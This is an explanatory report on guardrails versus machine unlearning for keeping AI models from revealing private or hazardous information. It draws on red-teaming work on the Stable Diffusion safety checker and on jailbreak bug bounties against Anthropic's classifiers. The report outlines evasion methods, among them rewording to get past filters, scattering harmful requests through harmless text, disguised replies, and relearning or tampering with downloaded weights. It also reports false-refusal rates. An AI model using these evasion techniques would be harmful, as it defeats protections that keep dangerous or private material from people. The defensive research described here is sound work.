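# Guardrails and unlearning: what each can keep an AI model from revealing, and where each fails

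## What guardrails are, what unlearning is, and where each acts

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous amount of writing, including web pages, books and computer code. Some of that writing contains things a developer does not want the model to reveal, such as a private person's phone number, the text of a copyrighted novel, or technical material that would help someone build a weapon. Developers can prevent this in two broad ways. They can put protections around the model, called guardrails, or they can change the model itself until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the material, which is called unlearning.

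When either a guardrail or unlearning works, the user doesn't see the phone number. The difference is whether the number is still in the model, which matters if someone gets hold of the model itself or if the number's owner asks for it to be deleted.

### One request, from the user to the reply

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567" as an example of training data. Suppose an assistant was trained on a page containing this sentence, the company behind the assistant wants to keep the number private, and a user types "What is Susan's phone number?"

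The company's service first adds its own text, the **system prompt**, to the user's message. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as not to give out private contact details. It affects the model only as part of the text from which the model computes its reply. Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise and say they may or may not work.

The **input filter** comes next. This program checks each user request and blocks any that matches what the company has forbidden. It can be as simple as a list of words, or a second model trained to sort requests into allowed and forbidden. If the filter flags the question about Susan, the assistant's model never receives it.

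Otherwise the model computes a reply, which depends on the text it is given and on its **weights**, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set. The weights stay the same while the model answers. Unlearning changes the weights, so it happens before the user types anything.

The reply then goes through the **output filter**, which checks what the model has written and withholds it if it contains something forbidden. An advantage over an input filter is that an output filter can catch the number however innocently the user phrased the question, provided the number appears in a form the filter can recognise. Both kinds of filter can also cause a **false refusal**, in which a protection blocks a harmless request, such as one for the number of Susan's Bakery.

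Once a reply passes the output filter and reaches the user, the company has no further technical control over it. Bogen and colleagues stress this because an innocuous reply can still serve a harmful purpose, and no protection inside the system can account for every use of it.

To block Susan's number, an output filter needs either some record of the number or a general rule against phone numbers. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spider-Man. A filter that catches pictures of him was probably trained on pictures of him, so a company could remove him from the model and still have him elsewhere in the system. This is awkward with private data, because the operator may have to keep the information it has promised not to show.

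### The model, and the system around it

Strictly speaking, the model is only the middle of this route. The system prompt and the two filters belong to the system around it. They are *guardrails*, meaning protections around a model that leave its weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues borrow the terms "back end" and "front end" for the same division. The back end turns training data into a model, and the front end turns a prompt into a reply. Guardrails work at the front end, while unlearning alters the model that the back end produced, in the hope of changing its replies.

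How the developer releases a model determines how much of the route a user has to pass through. Users reach a **hosted model** only through the developer's service, so every request passes through every filter, and the developer can tighten a filter without changing the model. An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Someone who runs it on their own computer runs only the model, which is the middle of the route. As Bogen and colleagues note, such a model cannot carry system-level guardrails by itself. A business that builds a product on it can add its own filters, but someone trying to get Susan's number has no reason to.

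Protections inside the weights remain when someone downloads a model, but that person also has the means to undo them. **Tampering** is changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and reply) to undo a protection. **Relearning** is the return of unlearned knowledge after a little further training, whether intended or not. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a defence against misuse, but they state that their method does not prevent relearning once the weights are public. Relearning can also happen in hosted models, since some providers let customers train them further on their own examples. For that case, Li and colleagues suggest that the provider unlearn the dangerous material after the customer's training and before the model goes back into service.

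### Why nobody can simply delete the phone number

An administrator can remove Susan's number from a database by deleting the row that holds it, leaving the other rows unchanged. A model has no such row to delete, because during training each example slightly changes a great many weights, and later examples change the same weights again. What the model can say about Susan is therefore spread over weights that it also uses for everything else. Bogen and colleagues state that there is no clean way to identify and delete one training example from a model's weights.

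The training data, by contrast, are something like a database. A developer can search them before training starts, remove the page with Susan's number, and train a new model on the rest. Because the page was never in the new model's data, it cannot have affected the weights. This is **retraining from scratch**, and researchers define unlearning by comparison with it. It is very expensive, often prohibitively so for today's largest models, because it discards all the earlier training. Most research on unlearning aims to find a cheaper way to produce nearly the same model.

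"Nearly the same place" has a mathematical form. Call the whole training set *D*. The **forget set** *F* is the part of it that the model should lose, here the page about Susan. The **retain set** *R* is the rest of *D*, on which the model should perform as before. Training involves chance (the order in which examples come up, for one), so two runs on identical data give two somewhat different models. The definition therefore compares the whole spread of models that a procedure could produce. Write Θ_R for a model trained on *R* alone, Θ′ for a model trained on *D* that has afterwards gone through unlearning, and 𝓛 for the spread, or probability distribution, of each. In the formulation that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, adopt, unlearning is exact if, for every *D* and every *F* within it,

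𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R)

Hardly any method for large models meets this, so researchers mostly settle for the approximate version, in which some chosen measure of the distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ:

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

One popular choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much the result of a computation can give away about any one person in the data. It requires, for every set *S* of possible results,

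Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same again with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier with one model than with the other. An observer who saw the finished model could hardly tell whether Susan's page had ever been in the training data.

In experiments, researchers usually use "retain set" more loosely, to mean a sample of ordinary text that they train on alongside the forget set to preserve the model's other abilities. They don't run the whole of *D* through the model again for this. Li and colleagues used a collection of Wikipedia text.

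Retraining without the deleted data removes that data's influence, but the retrained model may still give out Susan's number. The number may also appear in an old club newsletter that nobody removed from the training data. Even if no copy remains there, Bogen and colleagues point out, a model that has seen many other phone numbers may still produce hers. A user can also paste the newsletter into the request. This is **reintroduction in the prompt**, supplying information the model was made to lack, either in the prompt or through a search tool. The model can then use the information as if it had never been removed. None of these cases violates the definition of unlearning, because the retrained model, Θ_R, would behave in the same way.

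Someone also has to decide what goes into the forget set, which is difficult for anything less definite than a phone number. Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a forget set for Spider-Man should include photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Without them, the model may still be able to draw him, but a set that included everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would make the model lose a good deal that nobody objected to.

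### From the right to erasure to dangerous topics

The idea of unlearning is older than language models. More than two decades ago, a paper on "decremental learning" showed how to remove examples from a trained support vector machine, an early kind of classifier, and the term "machine unlearning" was in use by 2015. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which passed in 2016 and took effect in 2018, gave the research its purpose. Its Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Many researchers think this right covers trained models as well as stored records, though that is still disputed. If it does, scrapping a model trained on thousands of people's data because one of them asked seems disproportionate, so researchers wanted a method that removes one person's influence and leaves the rest.

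Early work on unlearning dealt mostly with classifiers, models that choose an answer from a fixed list. Unlearning might change such a model's label for a particular photograph from "cat" to "dog", but not the list of possible answers. A model that writes text can produce practically anything, so people also began to ask for models that would not say certain things, whichever training pages the ability came from. Interest grew quickly too, and Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning or model forgetting on a large preprint server up to 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

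Li and colleagues applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge in 2024. At the time, developers relied mainly on training models to decline harmful requests, and attackers had found many prompts that got around this training. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model without the knowledge would have little to reveal even if an attack succeeded. In a privacy case the forget set is the complete list of what has to be removed, but for a topic such as bioweapons it is only a sample, and the method has to generalise to related knowledge outside the set. In May 2024 the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments had commissioned for a summit in Seoul, already listed machine unlearning as something that can help to remove undesirable capabilities.

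### Removal, suppression and refusal training

By then, "unlearning" was used for two aims. **Removal** means ending the influence of certain training data on the weights. **Suppression** means making certain outputs less likely or blocking them, whether or not the knowledge remains in the weights. An output filter that catches Susan's number is only suppression. Retraining without her page is removal, but the model may still reveal her number if the club newsletter, which also contains it, is still in the training data.

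Much of what researchers publish as unlearning lies between these two. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts this work into levels. At the lowest, behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material in response to ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may persist in the weights and adversarial prompts may bring it back. The survey places most methods that adjust the weights through further training at this level. At the next level, the method has weakened the knowledge in the model's internal representations, but partial recovery may still be possible.

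**Refusal training** is further training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It is usually what users encounter when an assistant says it cannot help. Like unlearning, it changes the weights, so it remains in place if somebody downloads the model. But it targets the reply, so a model that declines to give Susan's number may still hold it in its weights exactly as before. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class refusal training as suppression that works through the weights in *SoK*, a survey that sorts unlearning methods by intention. **Circuit breaking** is a related kind of training that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material while preserving the rest. It acts deeper in the model than refusal training, but neither method tries to make the model match one that was never trained on the material.

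| Protection | What the developer changes | Present in downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text that goes in with each request | No |
| Input filter | A separate program in front of the model | No |
| Output filter | A separate program behind the model | No |
| Refusal training | The weights, to change the reply | Yes, until someone trains it away |
| Circuit breaking | The weights, to scramble representations of harmful material | Yes, unless tampering undoes it |
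| Unlearning | The weights, so that the model acts as if it lacked the material | Yes, unless relearning or tampering undoes it |
| Retraining from scratch | The training data, and with them every weight | Yes; the user can still supply the material |

### The quarrel over the word

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" should be used only for the first of these aims. They define it as deleting a precisely specified data set, with success measured against a retrained model. They would call everything else by another name, such as suppression, editing or alignment.

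Their main argument is that the other goals depend on somebody's policy. If a model is supposed to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone also has to decide whether "forget Stephen King" covers his life, his novels, or the films other people made from them. The training data doesn't settle either question. With a specified forget set, there is, at least in principle, a fact about what a model trained without those examples would have done.

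They add a case in which the two usages give different results. A developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model produced, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Later the developer has to unlearn the solutions. If the test is whether the model still answers those particular problems, a model that refuses them all passes, even though it keeps the skill it gained. That model fails if the test is comparison with one retrained without the solutions, because the retrained model would be worse at all mathematics and might still get a few of those problems right.

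Ren and colleagues define unlearning much more broadly. They too treat a model retrained without the data as the ideal, but they compare only the outputs, and they allow methods that leave the weights unchanged and only add something to the prompt. By their definition, a well-chosen system prompt can count as unlearning. Bogen and colleagues note that this broader meaning has become common, and say that output suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning anything.

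Yoon and colleagues are right that loose usage lets a paper invoke the right to erasure in its introduction and then report only that the model stopped answering a list of questions. Their definition fits Susan's case well but fits the weapons case badly, because a developer there has no interest in matching a model that never saw certain files if that model could still explain the dangerous step from its other training data. They concede this, but reply that it is a different goal and should have a different name. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors qualify it and tie each qualifier to a stated guarantee.

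Most of the literature has not adopted their usage so far, and following it here would mean relabeling much of the published work. In the rest of this report, **unlearning** means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material, such as a dangerous topic. The term does not cover guardrails, whatever their effect on the reply, or refusal training. The definition leaves open whether a particular method removes the material or just suppresses it, which only tests can show.

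### WMDP and MMLU

Nearly every such test on dangerous topics uses two sets of questions. The first is **WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues built as a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%. An unlearning method does well if it lowers a model's score to about that level.

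WMDP tests a proxy for dangerous knowledge because publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is what any student should be able to ask about, such as "Mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell", and unlearning should leave it alone. The highest is actual instructions for weapons, and WMDP contains none. Its questions come from the middle level, which is expert material that is a precursor to the dangerous kind or close to it. A question of the same form on a harmless subject would be "Which part of a cell releases most of its usable energy?", with the options mitochondrion, nucleus, ribosome and cell wall.

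The number of questions in the set depends on the version. The preprint version has 4,157, more than half of them on cybersecurity and only 412 on chemistry. The version in the published paper by Li and colleagues has 3,668, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the copy in a test library from the UK's AI Security Institute. In April 2024 the team removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms.

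Li and colleagues checked how well the public questions work as a stand-in by using 122 biology questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is some support for the stand-in, but it covers only one subject and one unlearning method. Li and colleagues also say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions don't cover open-ended exchanges in which the user supplies missing information.

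The second set, **MMLU**, shows what else the model lost. It comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) and consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. The high-school psychology questions, for example, resemble those in the American Advanced Placement exams. Researchers report the two scores side by side, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does for models that never had the dangerous material in their training data. They hope for a WMDP score near 25% and an MMLU score that has hardly changed.

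However, an average over 57 subjects can hide severe damage in a few. If a method cut a model's accuracy from 60% to the level of guessing in two subjects, the overall score would fall by only about 1.2 points, assuming every subject counts equally. MMLU includes virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what WMDP tests, and Li and colleagues found that their own method did heavy damage in both, while college biology and computer science held up.

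## Deciding what must be prevented and who might try to get it

Anyone choosing between filters and unlearning has to decide exactly what must not happen and who might try to make it happen. The answers determine which protections could help, because some would not address the threat even if they worked perfectly.

### A record, a topic or a kind of output

Susan's complaint about her phone number could mean more than one thing. She may object that the company trained on her page at all. If so, the company has to remove that page's influence on the weights, even if nobody ever asks the assistant about her. It can at least identify the page exactly.

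A developer worried about weapons has a vaguer target, the model's knowledge of a topic. In Yoon and colleagues' example of bomb-making, the developer might want the model to lose only step-by-step instructions, or also the chemistry behind them. A few items are dangerous enough to leave out of the training data altogether, such as Bogen and colleagues' example of the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. With most training data, the danger comes from combining pieces that are harmless separately and have plenty of legitimate uses.

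Sometimes the developer cares only about keeping a certain kind of output from users, whatever the weights contain. A company may not want its assistant to print anyone's home phone number, or its image generator to produce explicit pictures. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases this is what people who call for unlearning really care about.

### Five mismatches between goals and methods

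Problems arise when someone wants one of these things but uses a method meant for another. Bogen and colleagues list five such mismatches.

Suppressing an output is not a substitute for removing the data. If Susan's complaint is that nobody asked for her consent, a filter that hides her number does not address it. The filter would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required companies to remove a training example, either.

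Removing the data does not guarantee that the output disappears, as in the example of Susan's number. If a developer deleted every document about a toxic molecule and retrained from scratch, the new model might still derive the formula from high-school chemistry.

A model also differs from its outputs, because a reply depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Suppose a company retrains its model without one man's records but keeps those of many people like him. A user who enters the man's address and a few other public details might still get a correct inference about his health. The difference also matters when researchers test a change to the weights, because they usually judge it by reading a sample of replies.

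People can also use harmless outputs to do harm. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source and lacks only the details of one chemical reaction. A model's explanation of that reaction is innocuous by itself, so a filter would be unlikely to block it.

The fifth mismatch is that both unlearning and filters have side effects. To be sure that a model could not derive the toxic molecule, a developer might have to remove its knowledge of high-school chemistry, and the model could then no longer help students with the subject. Filters also refuse some harmless requests.

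A developer can avoid confusing removal with suppression by picking the method that fits the target. The other mismatches are harder to avoid, and side effects grow as the target gets broader.

### Three kinds of access

The ordinary user of a hosted model asks questions and reads the replies. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, call this user "honest but curious". Such a user may well ask for Susan's number, but doesn't design prompts to get around the protections or adjust the next question based on the last reply.

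A determined user of the same service still sees only text, but may rephrase a request hundreds of times or write a program to do it. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists what stays hidden from such a user, including the weights, the internal activations and the full set of scores from which the model picks each next word. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* treats suppression as enough against casual attempts but not against a systematic search. Some attackers also know which family a model belongs to, or that its developer has applied unlearning, and can plan accordingly. If the service lets customers train the model further, a determined user can do some of what otherwise requires having the weights.

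Someone who holds the weights can run the model without any filter, inspect its activations and train it again. *Dual-Space Smoothness* tests this kind of attacker, who has the unlearned model and a small part of the forget set, but not the model as it was before unlearning. An attacker who had the earlier version could use it directly, without having to reverse the unlearning.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts. Good results in these evaluations are therefore little evidence that a model would resist an attacker who has downloaded it.

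The defender may also have limited access to the model. A business that builds its product on another company's hosted model cannot make the model unlearn anything because it has no access to the weights. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, lists the methods such a business can still use: prompts, filters, control over what a search tool retrieves, changes to any external memory, and intervention in the model's choice of words as it writes. These can be useful, but the information may remain in the model and resurface when somebody paraphrases the question. The survey advises these businesses not to claim they have removed anything from the model unless tests that tried to recover it support the claim.

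### When only the outputs matter

Thaker and colleagues use these differences in access to defend guardrails against the charge that they are not real unlearning. They concede that guardrails do not meet the definition of unlearning, and they expect their own filters to fail a statistical comparison with a retrained model. But a customer of a hosted service sees only the replies and cannot compare the two models, and a filter could protect Susan in those replies as well as an unlearned model could.

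Thaker and colleagues argue that further training is a brittle way to make a model forget, and that nobody had conclusively shown it to be more robust than prompts or filters. This is a fair reply to the usual objection that unlearning goes deeper and is therefore harder to undo. It does not show that filters are robust, and Thaker and colleagues cite work suggesting that filters can be brittle too.

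They then consider people who have the weights. If the company published its model before Susan complained, unlearning her data in the next version does nothing about the copies already downloaded, which still contain whatever the model learned from her page. The question of unlearning her data, they say, "may be moot". If the company never published the model, users can reach it only through the service, so only the outputs matter to them. Unlearning personal data therefore looks futile in the first case and unnecessary in the second.

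Thaker and colleagues make an exception for harmful or toxic subjects. They suggest that an earlier release may matter less there, because businesses that build applications have an incentive to move to the newer model to protect their users and perhaps avoid liability. This is plausible for a chatbot that insults customers, but someone who wants weapons knowledge would simply keep the old copy.

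The argument is weaker when the user is dishonest. A determined user of a hosted model still gets only outputs, but these now include anything that any prompt can draw out, not just replies to ordinary questions. A filter has to recognise the number in whatever form it appears. If the number is not in the weights and the model cannot work it out, a reply that slips past the filter cannot reveal it. Removing the number from the weights is therefore a second line of defence, even for a hosted model. Thaker and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that "differencing" attacks may be possible through a service alone. These attacks compare a model's replies before and after a change, and the difference can hint at what the developer removed.

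Many models have weights that are private now but may be published later, a case that the choice between futile and unnecessary also leaves out. A company may run a model as a service for a year and then publish it, leaving the filters behind on its servers. Unlearning can still help in this case, because no earlier copy is in circulation, but the company has to do it before the first release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall weights once they are out, and that users sometimes weaken the built-in safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose. In 2025 OpenAI postponed what would have been its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019, citing safety concerns.

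A leak of a model's weights has the same effect as an open release, except that the developer does not choose when it happens. A developer that relies only on filters therefore also depends on keeping the weights secure and never deciding to publish them.

### The safety checker in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, shows the weakness of a filter that runs on a computer the developer does not control. Stability announced a release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and published the model for everyone 12 days later. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, reported that the model's weights leaked before the public release and that users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it. Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022).

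The public version came with a safety checker, which was an output filter for pictures. Developers had added it only three days earlier, according to Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, who worked out from the code what it did. The checker first turned each finished picture into a list of numbers, *v*, with the help of CLIP, a model that gives similar lists to pictures and captions with similar meanings. It then compared *v* with 17 stored lists, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, each of which stood for a forbidden concept. The comparison used cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. The user received a black image if

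cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ for at least one *i*

where *t*ᵢ was a threshold fixed in advance for each concept. Three more stored lists stood for depictions of children, and a picture close to any of them lowered the 17 thresholds, so that the checker became stricter.

Stability had published the lists of numbers but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 words exactly and came very close on the other two. All of them concerned nudity and sex, so the checker did nothing about violence or gore. Even for sexual content it was unreliable, since simple changes of wording got explicit pictures through. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. So businesses building on the model could not tell what the checker covered, or that they needed something else for violence.

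The checker also produced false refusals. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden or "a woman". *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the checker blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76% of a large set depicting everyday things and other common terms. Some of these were harmless attempts at a "system clock".

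These faults mattered only to people who left the checker on. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes it as "included by default" and adds that users can readily adjust its parameters. The checker was a separate program that ran after the model, so anyone running the model on their own machine could switch it off, and a better checker would not have changed that. On a website that offered Stable Diffusion, the same code was a real guardrail because visitors could not reach it.

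Stability's other safeguard was the licence, which made users responsible for legal and ethical use. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms do much once anyone can download the weights. They cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

Rando and colleagues recommended acting earlier, by removing sensitive pictures from the training data, which they thought was likely to be much more effective than any output filter. Stability did something similar for version 2.0 in November 2022, limiting explicit images by cleaning up the training data (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*). Mostaque told users that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because it could not safely allow both. As in the high-school chemistry problem, the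 danger lies in a combination, so the developer has to give up one of the parts. Some users called the change censorship. The cleaner data also had no effect on the earlier version, which people had been downloading for three months.

Researchers have since turned to "concept erasure" for image models, the counterpart of unlearning a topic in a language model. It changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the cost of retraining and the weakness of filters as the reasons for this shift.

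### Matching the protection to the target and the user

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* includes a table of the minimum defence needed against each kind of threat. Suppression is enough for copyrighted text, but for memorised personal data the method must weaken the information inside the model. For hazardous knowledge, the model must fully match a retrained one, and the survey finds no method that reliably achieves this.

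This is a useful start, but it combines cases that a developer needs to keep apart. The row for hazardous knowledge covers everyone from a person typing prompts to a person with the weights, so a company that never publishes its model faces the same requirement as one that does. Matching the retrained model may also be the wrong requirement, because a model that does so can still derive what the remaining data imply, as the chemistry example shows, and someone who holds its weights can train it on new material. For personal data, the survey's minimum may be too low, because weakening the information does not satisfy a person who is entitled to have a record removed.

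The choices below are the protections that could work in principle for each target and type of access, regardless of how well current versions work.

| What must be prevented | Ordinary user of a hosted model | Determined user of a hosted model | Someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record's influence on the weights | Retraining without the record, or unlearning that comes close to it; filters do not address this | The same | The same, if the developer does it before the first release |
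| The model's knowledge of a topic | Filters, refusal training or unlearning | Filters combined with unlearning or with training that leaves the material out | Training that leaves the material out, or unlearning that withstands further training; neither stops a person who supplies the material |
| A kind of output | A system prompt and filters, above all an output filter | An output filter that recognises the material in altered forms, which the developer keeps up to date | No guardrail; refusal training or circuit breaking, until someone undoes it |

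## Building a filter and setting its threshold

Most of the protections open to the developer of a hosted model are filters of some kind. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a definition that fits all of them. The developer has in mind some set *P* of permissible texts. A filter is a function *f* that passes a text *x* unchanged if it belongs to *P*, and otherwise replaces it with a permissible text *x′*, such as "I am unable to answer":

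*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* ∈ *P*, otherwise *x′*

The hard part is deciding whether *x* belongs to *P*.

### From an instruction to a classifier

A system prompt leaves that decision to the model. A developer can write or change an instruction such as "Do not give out private phone numbers" in a minute, but no separate program checks whether the reply complies. Developers can strengthen the instruction by training the model to rank the system prompt above anything a user writes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends this so that users cannot switch off safety behaviour or give the model a new role.

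A keyword list is the simplest separate check. It always gives a definite result, because a pattern, such as digits in the format of a phone number, is either there or not. But it misses Susan's number if the reply spells it out in words. Glukhov and colleagues also describe the opposite kind of list, which contains everything the system may accept or return. Such a system can't return anything unexpected, but the model then does little more than look up prepared answers.

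To block forbidden content regardless of its wording, developers use a classifier that scores how likely each text is to be forbidden. The developer chooses a **threshold**, and the system blocks every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Missing fewer harmful texts while also blocking fewer harmless ones requires a better classifier.

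The quickest way to get a classifier is to prompt an existing language model to judge whether a text breaks the rules. The alternative is to train a model further for this one job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The trained classifiers, built from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks than three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caused fewer extra refusals and needed less computation.

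### Training on examples generated from written rules

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and a developer cannot easily collect real conversations about making nerve agents. Sharma and colleagues instead generate the examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about which kinds of content are forbidden and which are allowed. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. They found that the rules on allowed content were essential for keeping false refusals down.

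A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, harmful and harmless, along with replies. A program translates and paraphrases these texts and wraps them in known attack techniques, so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. The researchers also give the language model descriptions of known attacks and have it invent new ones. Finally, they add a large pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors and train the classifier on the whole collection. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples. In their experiments, larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection at a fixed rate of false refusals.

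An assistant usually displays its reply as it writes, so an output filter that waited for the end would act too late. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier scores the reply after every **token** (a word or piece of a word), estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as a score passes the threshold.

They set the thresholds for the input and output classifiers together. First they capped false refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals for longer conversations and a 5% refusal rate for single questions. They set a separate limit for a test set that measures excessive refusals. Then they tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most test attacks within those limits.

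### The first study, from January 2025

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about the **universal jailbreak**, a way of prompting that gets past a model's protections on nearly every question in a subject. A trick that works only now and then would be of limited use to an untrained person trying to make a weapon, who would need help with many steps and could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

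About 183 of 405 invited people took an active part in a search for universal jailbreaks, attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind input and output classifiers. The search was run through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would give, and an answer with at least half as much of the harmful detail counted as a success. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, participants filed 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six.

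Even some of these partial successes overstated how well the attacks worked. In many of the best reports, the attackers had reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or had elicited very long answers that scored points through sheer length. One report seemed to succeed completely, but this was because a programming error let the service keep sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply.

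Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the two classifiers. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

The version that the participants attacked, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service. The low refusal figure people usually quote comes from a later version, which had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and rules that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also cut the success rate of machine-generated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but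 the participants never attacked it. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules from the bounty, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

The study therefore does not show that any one system both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and refused very little. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak, whereas the 2025 paper had reported none.

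### Reading the request and the reply together

The second study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), began with failures found in further tests. Some attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others had the model disguise its reply, sometimes so that it made sense only to a reader who knew the request. The output classifier received only the reply, so it could not decode such replies.

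Such disguises also make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This did not reassure them, because the difference between the two suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

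The remedy was a joint classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier. It scores the request, then scores the reply in the context of that request as the model writes. They compared it with a rebuilt version of the earlier design. As before, they paid testers to try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the earlier design, and 2 in 226,000 against the joint classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates. Only one attack on the joint classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

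The joint classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, because a larger model had to check every token of the reply.

### A cascade and a probe

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so a classifier that takes a lot of compute need not check all of them. In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, since each one leads only to a second check. In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By that estimate, the cascade needs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of checking everything with the large classifier, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. With newer models and other savings, the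 whole cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the joint classifier.

Testers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade. None of their attacks worked on all eight questions, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools.

An even cheaper first stage uses work that the model has already done. While the assistant writes, it computes activations for every token, and a **linear probe** is a small formula that turns those activations into a score:

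*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

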